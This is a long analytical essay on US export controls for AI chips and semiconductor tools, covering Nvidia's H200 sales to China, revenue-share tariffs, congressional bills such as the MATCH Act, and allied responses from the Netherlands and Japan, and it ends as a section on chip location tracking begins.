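The first argument for selling chips to China is that export sales help to fund research. *Nvidia cracks Beijing's nod for H200 chip sales* (Freifeld, Cherney and Mo, 2026) reports that China once provided 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

How much revenue Nvidia would lose without China depends on demand from its other customers. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips and has orders for 90 from outside China and 40 from China. A ban on sales to China would leave 10 chips unsold, even though China ordered 40. If the other customers wanted 100 or more, Nvidia would lose only whatever extra the Chinese buyers would have paid. Selling to China can also leave other customers short. In the first case, filling all 40 Chinese orders would leave 60 chips for customers who wanted 90.

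Nvidia has recently had strong demand from customers outside China. In the quarter to October 2026, its data centre business took in $107.6 billion, 110 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Nvidia's results, and only about 2 per cent of that came from China. TSMC's capacity and the supply of high-bandwidth memory limit how many chips Nvidia can make. The H200 needs both, so making more of them for China can mean making fewer chips for American data centres.

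### What blacklisting costs American suppliers

Most American exporters do not have other buyers waiting. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) estimated what these exporters lose when the US government blacklists their Chinese customers. The economists used a database of business relationships to find American suppliers of the Chinese entities on three Bureau of Industry and Security lists, including the Entity List. They compared these suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no blacklisted customers. The comparison ran from three years before a listing to three years after.

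One study measured investors' reactions in 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which a listing affected one of 156 suppliers. The suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 per cent more than wider market movements would explain, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and about $130 billion in total.

The suppliers did not make up for the lost customers at home or in allied countries within three years, and their revenue, profits and employment fell. Compared with similar firms, they also ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list and started 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared these customers might be listed later or resell the goods illegally. A control can therefore cost exporters more than the sales it bans, which makes π in the supplier's inequality larger than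 officials might expect.

The study is good evidence that controls hurt suppliers but weaker evidence that they slow innovation. Capital spending did not fall significantly, but that measure covers buildings and equipment rather than research. The $130 billion is investors' estimate of profits lost over many years, not an annual loss. The study covers restrictions on named customers, mostly from before the countrywide AI chip rules of October 2022. The typical supplier in the study struggled to replace Chinese customers, so the results do not easily apply to Nvidia during an AI boom.

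### Software habits and Chinese competitors

Supporters of selling also want Chinese developers to keep using American software. Programmers use Nvidia's CUDA platform to write software for its chips, and must adapt that software to run on Huawei's chips. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

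There are three objections to selling chips to China to keep its developers dependent on CUDA, Nvidia's software. China's government can see this dependence too and can limit it. Some of the dependence would remain under a ban, because Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips abroad or buy smuggled ones still use CUDA. The dependence is also hard to exploit, because each threat to stop sales gives developers a reason to learn Huawei's software.

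Selling chips to China also adds to its computing power. An H200 has about the same raw processing power as an H100, so 800,000 of them would provide more than twice the computing power of all the Ascend 950PRs that Huawei planned to make in 2026. A government that thinks the next few years of AI development are decisive may decide that influence over programmers does not justify supplying that much computing power.

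The remaining argument is that customers Nvidia loses will pay for its competitors' research. This is plausible, given Huawei's growing orders. But imports take sales from Chinese chipmakers only if those chipmakers could have supplied the chips themselves. Suppose Chinese companies want three million chips and domestic firms can make two million. Importing half a million adds to China's computing power without reducing domestic firms' sales, though it may lower the prices they can charge. Imports replace domestic chips only above one million.

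In 2026 Chinese fabs were running near capacity, so modest American sales would probably have done more to relieve China's chip shortage than to weaken Huawei. The argument that sales weaken Huawei gets stronger as Chinese output catches up with demand, but by then Beijing can more easily do without the imports and has more reason to block them.

### The H20, B30A and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the US export limits of October 2023. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell even this chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July the government said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the newly allowed sales to China. The government had not yet issued a regulation to collect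 the money when Nvidia reported its results later that month. Beijing was discouraging purchases by then, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

Nvidia also wanted to sell China the B30A, a chip from its newer Blackwell generation with about half the performance of the full version. President Trump had said in August that he might allow sales of a weakened Blackwell chip. In early November the White House told other agencies that it would not let Nvidia sell the B30A to China.

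On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and that the government would take a 25 per cent cut. The H200 is older than the B30A but has about six times the performance of the H20, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*. Washington had blocked the H20 eight months earlier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put the decision into effect on 13 January. It opened the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review and required sellers to show that the exports would not reduce supply for American customers. That condition addresses the scarcity problem, but officials may find it hard to check, since chipmakers reserve production capacity long in advance and know best how else they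 could have used it.

### Licences, orders and deliveries

An H200 sale needs an American export licence, Beijing's permission to import and an order from the customer. The number of licences, import permissions or orders is a poor guide to the other two figures, or to how many chips have arrived.

The best figures on licences come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the bureau approved just over 879,000 from December 2025 through May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers, including their subsidiaries. The last row of the table shows the rest of the total.

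| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| Others | about 307,000 from the two suppliers combined | |

The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that each buyer could get at most that many chips from each supplier. Alibaba had asked for about 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Critics in Congress objected that 31 per cent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But Business Today notes that only Tencent, of those four companies, was on the list when the bureau granted the licences. The Pentagon formally added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June.

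The records, dated 11 May 2026, list the chips as approved but not shipped. In January, Beijing had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to import a total of more than 400,000 H200s. But it was still working out the conditions, and a source told Reuters that they were too restrictive for customers to place orders. On 24 February, an American enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that many Chinese companies had placed orders and that Nvidia was restarting production.

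Deliveries began in the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress on 14 July that "very few" H200s had reached China, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first chips by 21 August. Beijing was licensing imports case by case, and most of the chips the companies were allowed to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

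Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the quarter to October. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips, a small fraction of the number licensed. In November the company told investors that it had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those the US government had already approved.

Accounts of Chinese demand conflict. Reuters reported in January that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, but Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in November that there were few orders. Both may be right if companies placed early orders hoping for Beijing's permission and did not confirm them when it failed to come. Either way, China gained much less computing power than the United States approved for sale.

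### What a payment does to the rule

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for handling licence applications. The administration therefore collects its share as an import tariff. Its January rule requires independent testing of the chips in the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan must pass through the country on their way to China. The 25 per cent tariff of 14 January 2026 applies when they enter the United States.

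Taking a share of the revenue from chip exports can lead a government to allow them even if the danger they pose hasn't changed. Suppose a government values an export control at 20, and the banned sales would bring a chip company 60 in revenue and 30 in profit. The government values company profits half as much as its own income, so it counts the lost profit as 15 and keeps the control. If it can charge 25 per cent of the revenue, it receives 15. The company's profit falls to 15, which the government counts as 7.5. Allowing the sales is now worth 22.5 to the government, more than the control, so it allows them.

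The revenue in 2026 was too small to give the US government a fiscal reason to allow sales. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, a tiny part of federal revenue, though about three times the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 budget. The political effect probably matters more. A president can present the payment as a good deal for taxpayers, but few voters will notice the benefit of blocking a sale. Income from each chip also gives officials a reason to approve more chips, which conflicts with the control's purpose of limiting the number sold.

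One reasonable defence of the charge is that it makes a sale to China less profitable than a sale to an American at the same price, so it could steer scarce chips towards American buyers. Economists also often recommend taxing a harmful activity instead of banning it, but a tax works best when officials can put a price on the harm from each additional unit. Nobody has explained why 25 per cent of the price compensates for the military risk of an H200, or why 15 per cent was enough for an H20.

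The payments give allied governments reason to think that American rules are negotiable. If Washington asks an ally to give up Chinese sales for security reasons, the ally can ask why its companies cannot pay a charge instead. The ally may also expect Washington to relax its own rule later, which would leave the ally's firms with lost customers and American firms with new ones. Beijing can also conclude that the rules are negotiable and hold out for better chips.

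### Congress and the chip lobby

The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Republican senator Jim Banks, would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025.

Eastland reports that Nvidia led the campaign against the act with the White House's support. The company said that it already put American customers first, so the act would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. Banks later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists. The technology industry was divided because chip buyers and sellers have different interests. Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the act.

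The final text of the defence bill, released on 7 December 2025, left the act out, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). This was the outcome Nvidia wanted. Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December.

The AI Overwatch Act started as a way for Congress to review individual licences. The version introduced in the House would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain exports, and would let Congress block a licence by joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). This review power is limited because a president can veto a joint resolution, and would probably do so to protect a licence from his own administration. Congress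 would therefore usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to block a licence.

The version attached to the defence bill goes further and would ban sales of the best chips outright. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that the ban would cover chips of Blackwell quality and last at least 18 months. Three days earlier, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) had described the ban as permanent. The two reports may be based on different drafts. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres.

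Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the ban would mainly stop him or a successor from allowing those sales later. Less advanced chips in the H200's class could presumably still be sold to China case by case. For the chips it covers, a ban written into law would also ease some of the allies' doubts, because officials could not lift it in exchange for a payment.

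A controversy at Nvidia improved the bills' chances in November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that Huang resigned over a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from Trump. Leaders of both parties then called for chip restrictions in the defence bill. Democrats had also won both chambers of Congress in that month's elections. Elizabeth Warren, who will chair the Senate Banking Committee from January, said the reinstatement made it more urgent to pass the bills and keep Nvidia from lobbying to kill them, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen.

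The controversy probably sped up a change already under way, since the committee vote in January had been nearly unanimous. It weakened Nvidia at the stage when companies and the White House usually press for final changes. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang himself said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* that Trump might find the bills hard to veto because he wants the defence spending that comes with them.

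### Did the H200 offer slow China's chip drive?

In the first year after Trump's announcement, Beijing did not abandon self-sufficiency in return for better American chips. It had discussed making companies buy a quota of domestic chips before importing foreign ones, and it kept most of the H200s out of the mainland. This fits the earlier point that a buyer with working fabs will keep building even after the risk of a cutoff falls, though that risk had not clearly fallen after the H20 reversals.

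Beijing's caution also partly supports Nvidia's argument. If H200s posed no threat to Chinese chipmakers, the government could have let companies import as many as they wanted and relieved a serious shortage. Its restrictions suggest that officials thought unlimited imports would take customers from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, though they may also have worried about hidden functions in American chips. Nvidia may therefore be right that large sales would slow those suppliers, but may be mistaken in assuming that Beijing would allow such sales.

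The episode cannot show what a long period of dependable sales would do. Nvidia sold H200s in substantial numbers for only about one quarter before it stopped, and those chips were too few to change the market. Chinese companies had already planned most of their 2026 production, and new fabs take years to build. The November 2026 American rule on remote access then pushed buyers back towards domestic chips, which makes the effects of the H200 sales even harder to isolate.

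It also doesn't settle whether Washington should have kept allowing sales of the best American chips to China after October 2022, when Chinese technology companies still preferred Nvidia. In a better test, H200s would enter China freely for a year or two while researchers tracked whether Huawei lost orders and whether SMIC postponed new production lines. If Huawei still sold every chip SMIC could make for it, the imports would have added to China's computing power without slowing its chip industry.

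## Allied toolmakers and replacement sales

How many AI chips China can make depends on the tools its fabs can buy, and American companies don't make all of them. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the large American toolmakers, sell machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. They don't make advanced lithography machines like those of ASML and Nikon. Applied and Lam compete with Tokyo Electron of Japan in deposition and etching. Tokyo Electron also makes most of the world's coater/developers, which coat a wafer with light-sensitive material and develop the pattern after exposure.

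A US control on tools therefore needs the Netherlands, which has machines the United States lacks. It needs Japan largely because Japanese toolmakers could take the orders that American ones turn down. Suppose two states make similar etching tools. Each earns 10 from a buyer while both sell, but if one stops, the other earns 16. Cutting the buyer off from the tools entirely would be worth 15 to each state. If only one state restricts sales, the buyer's supply falls by only 20 per cent (from 20 to 16), so the control is worth only 3 to each state. One state's payoffs are as follows.

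| Its choice | If the other restricts | If the other sells |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 15 | 3 |
| Sell | 16 + 3 = 19 | 10 |

Each state does better by selling, whatever the other does. Both therefore sell and get 10, although each would get 15 if both restricted. A penalty for selling must exceed 7 to make a state restrict while the other is still selling, but only 4 once the other has restricted.

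In lithography, however, ASML has no American competitor whose orders it could take. A fab also needs every kind of tool, so an American ban on etching machines can cost ASML sales, and a Dutch ban on lithography machines can cost Lam sales.

### What the toolmakers earn in China

Reports of China's share of ASML's 2025 sales differ because they use different totals. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, gives 29.1 per cent of all net sales, which include maintenance and upgrades. ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* gives 33 per cent of machine sales alone. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* puts net sales at €32.7 billion and machine sales at €24.5 billion, so China accounted for about €9.5 billion in total, of which €8.1 billion was for machines and €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrades.

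The table compares ASML with Tokyo Electron, whose figures are for an earlier financial year. The last row assumes that Chinese sales earn each company's average margin.

| | ASML, 2025 | Tokyo Electron, year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales | €32.7 billion | about ¥2.4 trillion |
| Sales to China | €9.5 billion (29%) | about ¥1 trillion (roughly 40%) |
| Operating margin | 35% | about 29% |
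| Operating profit from China | €3.3 billion | about ¥0.3 trillion |

ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026, but its total sales are growing fast. In July ASML (2026) raised its forecast for the year to between €43 billion and €45 billion, so sales to China would still be nearly €9 billion.

In the supplier's inequality, v(1 − r) + P > π, the lost profit π is at most the profit from sales to China, and it is smaller if the toolmaker can sell some of those machines elsewhere. For EUV machines, π is fairly small because chipmakers outside China want them, and r is zero because no other company makes them. The Dutch government could therefore withhold EUV machines from China at little cost.

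Restrictions on DUV machines cost the Netherlands more. In 2025 China bought more of these machines than ASML had expected, which made up for weak demand elsewhere. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports an estimate by ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, that a full ban on servicing would reduce revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. On 2025 figures, that loss of operating income would be €1.8 billion to €1.9 billion a year. Servicing and upgrades in China brought in only about 4 per cent of ASML's revenue, so the estimate presumably includes lost machine sales.

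For Tokyo Electron, r is higher, because American companies make comparable tools and Chinese ones are catching up. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. On commercial grounds, Japan has less reason than the Netherlands to restrict sales, but it probably has a higher v, because China is a nearby military threat and Japan depends on the United States for defence.

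### The understanding of January 2023

The United States first relied on persuasion to get the Netherlands to hold back ASML's EUV machines from China. Under the rules of the time, it could not block a sale itself because the machines contained too little American technology. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, says that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and that American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed in 2019.

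After imposing export controls in October 2022, the United States asked the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from selling advanced Chinese fabs the kinds of tools that American firms could no longer sell them. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. The Netherlands and Japan then each wrote a rule under existing law.

Japan's trade ministry added 23 kinds of chipmaking tools to its export control list under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, effective July 2023. They included machines for cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and inspection. Exporters needed a licence for each sale, except to about 40 friendly countries.

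The Dutch rule of September 2023 covered immersion DUV machines from ASML's NXT:2000i model upwards, as well as some deposition tools. Trade policy is normally an EU power, but Article 9 of the EU's regulation on dual-use goods lets a member state control unlisted goods for public security reasons.

Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rule named China, and both left out much of what the United States had restricted. The Dutch rule did not cover ASML's older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The United States had barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese fabs, but the Netherlands and Japan placed no similar limit on their citizens. Both governments could control goods and technology leaving their own territory, but they had no equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule to extend those controls abroad.

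Chinese chipmakers stocked up on machines before the Dutch rule took full effect, then used gaps in the rule to keep buying. They accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's machine sales in 2022 and about 40 per cent in 2024.

### Exemptions for governments that align

In October 2023 the US government closed one of the gaps in Dutch controls by requiring US licences for ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines when they were going to advanced Chinese fabs, however little American content they had. The requirement did not apply if the exporting country controlled the same machines. In September 2024 the Netherlands added them to its own list, and ASML announced that it would apply to the Dutch government for licences instead of the US government. The Dutch government then extended its controls to some measuring and inspection equipment from April 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export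 controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* describes. Japan also widened its list in 2024, adding scanning electron microscopes used to analyse chips.

In December 2024, the United States offered the same bargain on a larger scale. It extended the foreign direct product rule to many foreign-made chipmaking tools bound for China. It exempted exports from about 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. That summer, American officials had reportedly warned the Dutch and Japanese governments that Washington might use the rule against their toolmakers.

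An exempt government decides for itself whether to license a sale, and its companies don't have to submit the transaction to American officials. This is valuable even if the home government refuses the same sales Washington would have. But the December 2024 exemption applied to whole countries, so once the Netherlands and Japan had it, they had little to gain by restricting the tools and services their own rules still left out.

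### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act would set a deadline for closing the remaining gaps. Two texts date from April 2026: the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate text | House text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US rules | 150 days | 240 days |
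| One possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Companies whose plants the text singles out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Servicing at restricted plants | licence, with a policy of denial | licence |
| Expiry | none | after five years |

Both versions of the bill restrict particular tools and particular plants. The tool restrictions cover all of China, as well as Russia, Iran and North Korea. They apply to equipment that none of these countries makes in large volumes at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The Senate text defines a large volume as enough to meet 75 per cent of these countries' demand. The bill is meant for tools with a low r in the inequality.

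The Senate text covers every immersion DUV machine and tools for making the vertical connections in stacked memory. The House committee dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. At restricted plants, which include advanced Chinese fabs and Chinese toolmakers' factories, the controls extend to almost anything the United States can claim authority over. Existing fabs owned by companies such as Samsung and TSMC are exempt.

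American officials would have to start negotiating with the allies as soon as the bill became law. To extend the deadline, they would have to certify that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. If an ally still had no matching controls when the time ran out, the Commerce Department would have to control its tools directly, through the American parts inside them, or both. The rules would cover a tool with any American content, or with even one chip that a foreign fab had made using American equipment, and so would apply to almost every modern machine.

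Under the Senate text, officials could impose controls on an ally's exports only after certifying that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially harm national security, so the administration could delay the controls by withholding that certification. Under the House text, the controls would take effect unless officials certified that every allied supplier had aligned. Under both versions, the United States could lift its controls once an ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own.

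The version cleared for the defence bill probably combines the House text's deadline for allies with softer limits on servicing. On 3 December 2026 Hindustan Times reported a deadline of eight months, which matches the House text. The next day Eastland reported that negotiators had agreed to require US permission for servicing instead of banning it outright. The effect on toolmakers would then depend largely on how often the Commerce Department granted permission.

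### Why servicing may matter more than new sales

A ban on new machines does not affect those already in China. Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, over twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to one estimate cited by Hindustan Times. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough to expand for three years.

Those machines need regular calibration, spare parts and software updates. Small errors in alignment matter most to fabs such as SMIC's, which print one layer in several exposures. According to IO+, yields would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance.

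Suppose a country has 300 machines and would buy 50 more next year. Under a sales ban, it would lose the output of those 50 machines. A servicing ban would reduce output by more than that if the existing machines' output fell by over a sixth. This loss would also be hard to reverse quickly, since new machines could not make up for the lost output.

But servicing also gives ASML some control over its machines in China, which a ban would end. Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, could hire ASML's local engineers and take the machines apart to learn how they work, according to a pseudonymous industry veteran quoted by Hindustan Times. Chinese technicians probably could not match ASML's maintenance at first, but they would have to learn, and they would have hundreds of machines to practise on. A licence requirement lets Washington keep some machines running under ASML's supervision,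 such as those making ordinary chips for cars, while refusing service at SMIC's advanced fabs.

### The Dutch case and the sponsors' reply

The Dutch government had lobbied against the bill since June 2026. By 18 November it had formally rejected the bill's reach beyond American territory as "unacceptable". It insists that export controls are a national decision and prefers to judge sales case by case. It also fears that the bill would push China to develop its own tools faster and would damage European industry. On 25 November Tom Berendsen, the foreign minister, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill from passing.

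Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua relays reporting by POLITICO. Germany is home to two of ASML's key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, and Zeiss warned that the burden would fall disproportionately on European companies. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". Poland's deputy minister, Michał Baranowski, was less combative and called on both sides to cooperate over China rather than threaten each other, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*.

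The bill's sponsors reply that the voluntary approach has had years to work. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 and that Huawei's Ascend chips depend on such equipment. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that China will use these machines to develop competitors that eventually drive out ASML and other foreign toolmakers. The sponsors also want American toolmakers to compete on equal terms. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, describes the bill's purpose as closing "the allied gap".

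Šefčovič said there was no leakage from European controls. He and the sponsors may both be right, because most of the machines China bought were legal to sell. They disagree about how much the rules should cover. The Dutch have a good argument that a broad ban would hurt industries besides AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and needs DUV machines to make more. The sponsors also have a good argument that a licence based on the buyer's stated purpose is hard to enforce, because fabs can use the same machines for ordinary and advanced chips.

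The bill could speed up Chinese toolmaking, but this effect is easy to overstate because Beijing already wants to replace foreign tools and Chinese fabs already have to buy many domestic ones. A ban would add guaranteed customers for Chinese lithography tools, where Chinese companies are weakest. Both versions of the bill also cover components, so a ban would cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign ones.

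### How Europe and Japan could respond

The EU has two legal instruments it could use if the MATCH Act passed. One is the Blocking Statute of 1996, which forbids European companies from complying with the foreign laws it lists. The European Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act to that list, and ASML would then have to break either European or American law. When the EU used the statute to protect trade with Iran in 2018, most large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. ASML has even more to lose, since it needs American parts as well as American customers.

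The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, is a better fit. It covers cases where another country threatens trade or investment to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. If a qualified majority of member states agrees that this has happened, the EU can impose tariffs or restrict access to public contracts, services and investment. The MATCH Act's deadline resembles such a threat because the Netherlands could avoid American controls on ASML by changing Dutch law. But a trade war over ASML's Chinese sales could cost other European exporters more than those sales are worth.

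At the November meeting, ministers chose to continue discussions. France's trade minister said he would wait for Congress to decide. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video, also agreed to further discussions but stressed that the bill came from Congress. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December.

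Japan appears to have left most of the public opposition to the Dutch, although its toolmakers are just as exposed. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, names Nikon and Canon along with ASML as the bill's main targets. Tokyo has reasons to avoid a public quarrel because it relies on American protection and shares many American concerns about China. A rule that also binds Applied and Lam would at least stop them from taking Tokyo Electron's Chinese customers. Japan could therefore accept tighter controls more easily if Washington applied them equally to all three companies and refused its own firms' requests for exceptions.

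China could punish companies that comply. Under decrees it adopted in 2026, foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions risk heavy penalties. Such a penalty adds to π in the supplier's inequality, so Washington would need a larger P to outweigh it.

### What held CoCom together

The United States has faced this problem before. In 1949 it and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty. Its members agreed by consensus on common lists of controlled goods, and every member had to consent before a sale could be exempted. A company that lost an order because of the controls could therefore be fairly confident that no competitor in another member state would get it.

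Members probably accepted this mainly because they feared the Soviet Union. American money also helped. Western Europe was receiving Marshall Plan aid, and the Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to countries that exported strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. As Europe recovered and aid ended, the threat weakened. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter limits that CoCom had applied to China, and other members followed.

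The closest precedent for the MATCH Act came in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. He extended US controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms using American technology. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour their contracts. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver equipment for the Soviet Union despite the American ban. The court found no basis in international law for applying the ban to the company. Reagan lifted the controls in November.

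Coercion worked better after the Toshiba affair than in the pipeline dispute. In 1987 it emerged that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union milling machines and controls that could help it make quieter submarine propellers. Japan tightened its export law that year, and Congress imposed sanctions on both companies in 1988. The sales broke rules that Japan and Norway had already accepted, whereas in the pipeline dispute the United States was trying to impose a new policy that European governments opposed. The Dutch objection to the MATCH Act is closer to the pipeline dispute, although the Dutch accept some of the underlying controls.

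CoCom ended in 1994, after the Soviet collapse removed its purpose. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, has 42 members, including Russia. Each member decides on its own exports, and none can veto another's sale. Members set the control lists by consensus, so any one of them can block an addition, which makes the arrangement nearly useless for new controls that Russia opposes. This is one reason the United States, the Netherlands and Japan made a separate deal in 2023. But that deal gave the Netherlands and Japan no veto over American exceptions. The United States could ask them to give up DUV sales while it let Nvidia sell H200s to China for a share of the revenue, and European critics of the MATCH Act have complained about this.

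### Compliance now, fewer American parts later

The MATCH Act would change an ally's choice. The Netherlands can now keep the profit from a sale, π, by refusing to restrict it. If the United States would block the sale anyway, the Netherlands loses π whether it refuses or not, but adopting the rule at least lets the Dutch government issue the licences. The bill could therefore secure Dutch compliance even if the Dutch see no benefit in the control itself, as long as ASML has to obey American law.

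That hold on ASML depends on American parts and technology. Under a 25 per cent content threshold, a toolmaker could escape the controls by cutting the American share from 30 per cent to 24. The bill sets the threshold at zero, so a partial cut would not be enough. This makes escape much harder, but it also gives toolmakers a reason to aim for machines with no American technology.

Suppose ASML could redesign its DUV machines in five years for €5 billion, an invented figure slightly above its 2025 research budget. If that restored the €1.8 billion a year that Dassen expects the company to lose, the redesign would pay for itself just under three years after completion. ASML would have to replace light sources from its own plant in California and find chips made without American tools. The Dutch government would also have to allow the sales, and Chinese fabs would still have to want the machines.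 The US government could respond by making it harder for ASML to sell to Intel or to TSMC's fabs in Arizona, which matter more to ASML than China does.

Satellites provide a partial precedent. After the United States put commercial satellites under its arms-export rules in 1999, Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian company, sold satellites that it described as free of controlled American parts, and China launched several. The company later abandoned the product line after it emerged that an American supplier had misclassified some of the components. Removing American content thus worked for a time, but a single overlooked part could end the sales.

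A complete redesign of ASML's machines seems unlikely within the next few years, so coercion would probably work at first. European and Japanese toolmakers are more likely to shift gradually, by choosing suppliers outside the United States whenever they develop a new subsystem. Each choice would slightly reduce Washington's leverage in a later dispute, including one over a mutual limit. The Senate text calls an agreement with the allies the "best and most sustainable path" and includes a request that officials consider positive incentives. A standing committee with a common list, in which allies could also object to American exceptions, would give toolmakers less reason to leave the American supply chain.

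## Chip tracking and the buyer's distrust

Buyers of AI chips, like toolmakers, may turn away from American technology if it comes with conditions they dislike. Tracking lasts unusually long for such a condition, because it applies for as long as the chip works. The US government has a reason to want it, since a licence specifies where a chip may go, but officials can't use it to find out where the chip is a year later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s, and that the Justice Department had broken up by December 2025.

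### Timing a chip's reply

The satellite signals that phones use to find their position barely reach AI chips, which sit in racks inside buildings. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes a way to locate a chip by how quickly it replies. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

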